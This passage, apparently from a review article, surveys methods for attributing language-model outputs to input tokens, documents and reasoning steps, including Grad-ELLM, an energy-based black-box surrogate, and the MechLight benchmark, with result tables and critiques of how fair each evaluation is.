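Huang and Chan corrected for this by raising every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of tokens. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.25 keep 53% of the tokens on average. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the scores become 0.9 and 0.5, so they keep 70% on average and stay in the same order. Huang and Chan repeated the test for shares from 5% to 95% and combined the results into one number.

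They also proposed Grad-ELLM, a method that combines a model's attention with gradients each time it generates a token. It needs access to the model's internals. In the corrected test, Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, with 0.919 on Llama (runner-up 0.887) and 0.520 on Mistral (runner-up 0.517). However, its lead on Llama depends on one set of yes-or-no questions, where all the scores are much higher than on the other datasets. Without those questions, its average would be 0.55, below the 0.57 for plain attention. No method was clearly best for sufficiency.

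The attribution methods generally beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the tokens. Huang and Chan couldn't tell whether this was because the models needed a lot of context or because the methods ranked the most important tokens badly.

### When only the text is available

Most of these methods need at least the model's probability for a given string, which companies don't always provide. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) developed a method that needs only prompts and responses. They first train a small network to distinguish the target model's real prompt-response pairs from mismatched ones. They then use this network to train a second one, which selects the prompt sentences that best match a chosen sentence of the response.

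Training the new method takes 20,000 queries to the target model, after which it can explain answers without further queries. A version of LIME that compares only texts needs about 1,000 queries per prompt, so the new method needs fewer queries in total after about 20 prompts.

Rezaee and colleagues tested it on biographies that models wrote from lists of facts. They gave the model only the selected facts, then only the remaining ones, and measured how well each new text preserved the original sentence. The table shows the first result minus the second, so higher is better. "Meaning" is based on whether the new text implies the original sentence, and "probability" on how likely the model is to write that sentence again.

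| Method | Llama: meaning | Gemma: meaning | Llama: probability | Gemma: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 0.108 | 0.228 | 0.124 | 0.204 |
| LIME, text only | 0.131 | 0.250 | 0.421 | 0.421 |
| Matching words | 0.060 | 0.180 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| Model scores the facts itself | 0.066 | 0.289 | −0.147 | 0.014 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.283 | −0.180 | −0.130 |

LIME did better than the new method in every column, so the new method's main advantage is that it takes less computation. Matching words between the facts and the biography did best on probability, which suggests this task is too easy to show how well a method would work on answers that don't copy the prompt. The paper describes the new method as better than a model's own explanations, but on meaning it was better only for Llama.

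These tests used open models that the researchers treated as closed. For GPT-4o mini, which is closed, the main results only compare the new method's scores with scores from other language models asked which sentences mattered, and such agreement measures plausibility. The method also learns which prompts and responses usually go together, so it may miss an unusual influence on a particular answer.

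### Did the model use the document or its memory?

A user who supplies a document often wants to know whether the answer came from it. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test in which the correct explanation is known. The test pairs questions that a model can answer from memory with documents that give a different answer, so the model's answer shows which source it used. For example, a model would answer from memory that the football club Newport County is based in Newport, but the document places it in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", it must have used the document.

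There were four conditions:

- **Conflicting:** one document contradicts the model's memory.
- **Irrelevant:** one document is about something else, such as a wrestling company based in Santiago, but contains a possible wrong answer.
- **Double-conflicting:** two documents contradict the model's memory with different answers, such as Ankara and Calgary.
- **Mixed:** one document is irrelevant and the other contradicts the model's memory.

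Sun and colleagues compared four methods on five models (GPT-2 XL, two Pythia models and two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters) and four datasets. Three of the methods were leave-one-out, integrated gradients, and the attention weights of one head in the last layer. The fourth was their own method, MechLight, which searches all the layers for the head that most raises the logit of the model's answer relative to that of the competing answer, then highlights the words that head attends to.

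The first two results columns show the percentage of uncertainty about the model's source that the five highest scores removed. At 100%, the scores would always reveal the source. The last column shows how highly the method ranked the answer word in a single conflicting document. It is the average of 1 divided by the word's rank, so 1 is perfect and 0.33 corresponds to third place.

| Method | Document or memory? (conflicting) | Which of two documents? | Ranking of the answer word |
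|---|---|---|---|
| MechLight | 16.5% | 24.9% | 0.345 |
| Leave-one-out | 19.8% | 17.9% | 0.175 |
| Integrated gradients | about 9% | lower | 0.310 |
| Attention, last layer | about 9% | lower | 0.147 |

MechLight did best overall. When the document and the model's memory conflicted, leave-one-out was slightly better at identifying which one the answer came from, but its results varied much more between models and datasets. All the methods identified the source better when the document was irrelevant, but even the best results left about three quarters of the uncertainty about the source. Integrated gradients often found the answer word in the document but revealed little about whether the model had taken the answer from there. A highlight on "Ankara" is therefore weak evidence that the model used the document.

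The highlights were worse on the dataset with long contexts, where all four methods struggled to rank the answer word among the top ten. With two long documents, leave-one-out and integrated gradients tended to favour the later one, while the two attention-based methods favoured the earlier one. These preferences remained when Sun and colleagues swapped the documents, so they depended on position rather than content. The models may be sensitive to position, but since the methods favour opposite positions, at least some of the bias probably comes from the methods.

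Sun and colleagues also examined 50 failures per dataset in which the model copied the answer from the document but none of the top five tokens matched it. In shorter texts, the highlights often marked punctuation or words such as "The". In longer ones, they often marked names or descriptions near the answer. Sometimes they marked question words, such as "Who", which don't help a reader find the source.

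The comparison may be unfair to some methods. Integrated gradients used padding tokens as the baseline and only 10 points, which may have weakened its results. MechLight had an advantage because it was given both competing answers. In practice, a user would have to get the model's answer from memory by asking the question without the document, and if the answer changed, the user would already know that the document mattered. The test also didn't include ContextCite or AT2, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues designed for this kind of problem.

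### Long reasoning traces

Some recent models write a long series of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. AT2 can score the sentences of a trace by their influence on the final answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, using reading questions and questions about global opinions. AT2 again did about as well as methods that use many removals. But the model also writes the trace, so a highlight on one of its sentences does not show what led the model to write that sentence.

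A method has to follow the influence back through the intermediate steps to reach the prompt, as CAGE does. Errors can build up along the way. If a method assigned 90% of the influence correctly at each step and the errors never cancelled, only about 35% would be correct after ten steps. The result would also be hard to display, since a trace of 500 sentences has nearly 125,000 pairs in which one sentence could influence a later one.

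Removing part of a trace is also hard to interpret. The model may repeat a result such as "24 eggs" several times, which makes removing one mention at a time unreliable. The usual target also keeps the rest of the trace fixed, but without the deleted sentence, the model might have reasoned differently from that point on. Letting it continue freely would measure this effect, but the new trace might share few sentences with the original, so researchers would need another way to compare the two.

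No established test has known correct highlights for long answers. The benchmark by Sun and colleagues covers only short answers that come from one source. They suggest extending it to long answers by having a language model, or a measure of whether one text implies another, match each sentence of the answer to its best supporting source. This would identify text that supports the sentence, but the model may not have used that text. For reasoning traces, they propose computing scores at many points and combining them for each step, but they have not yet tested this.
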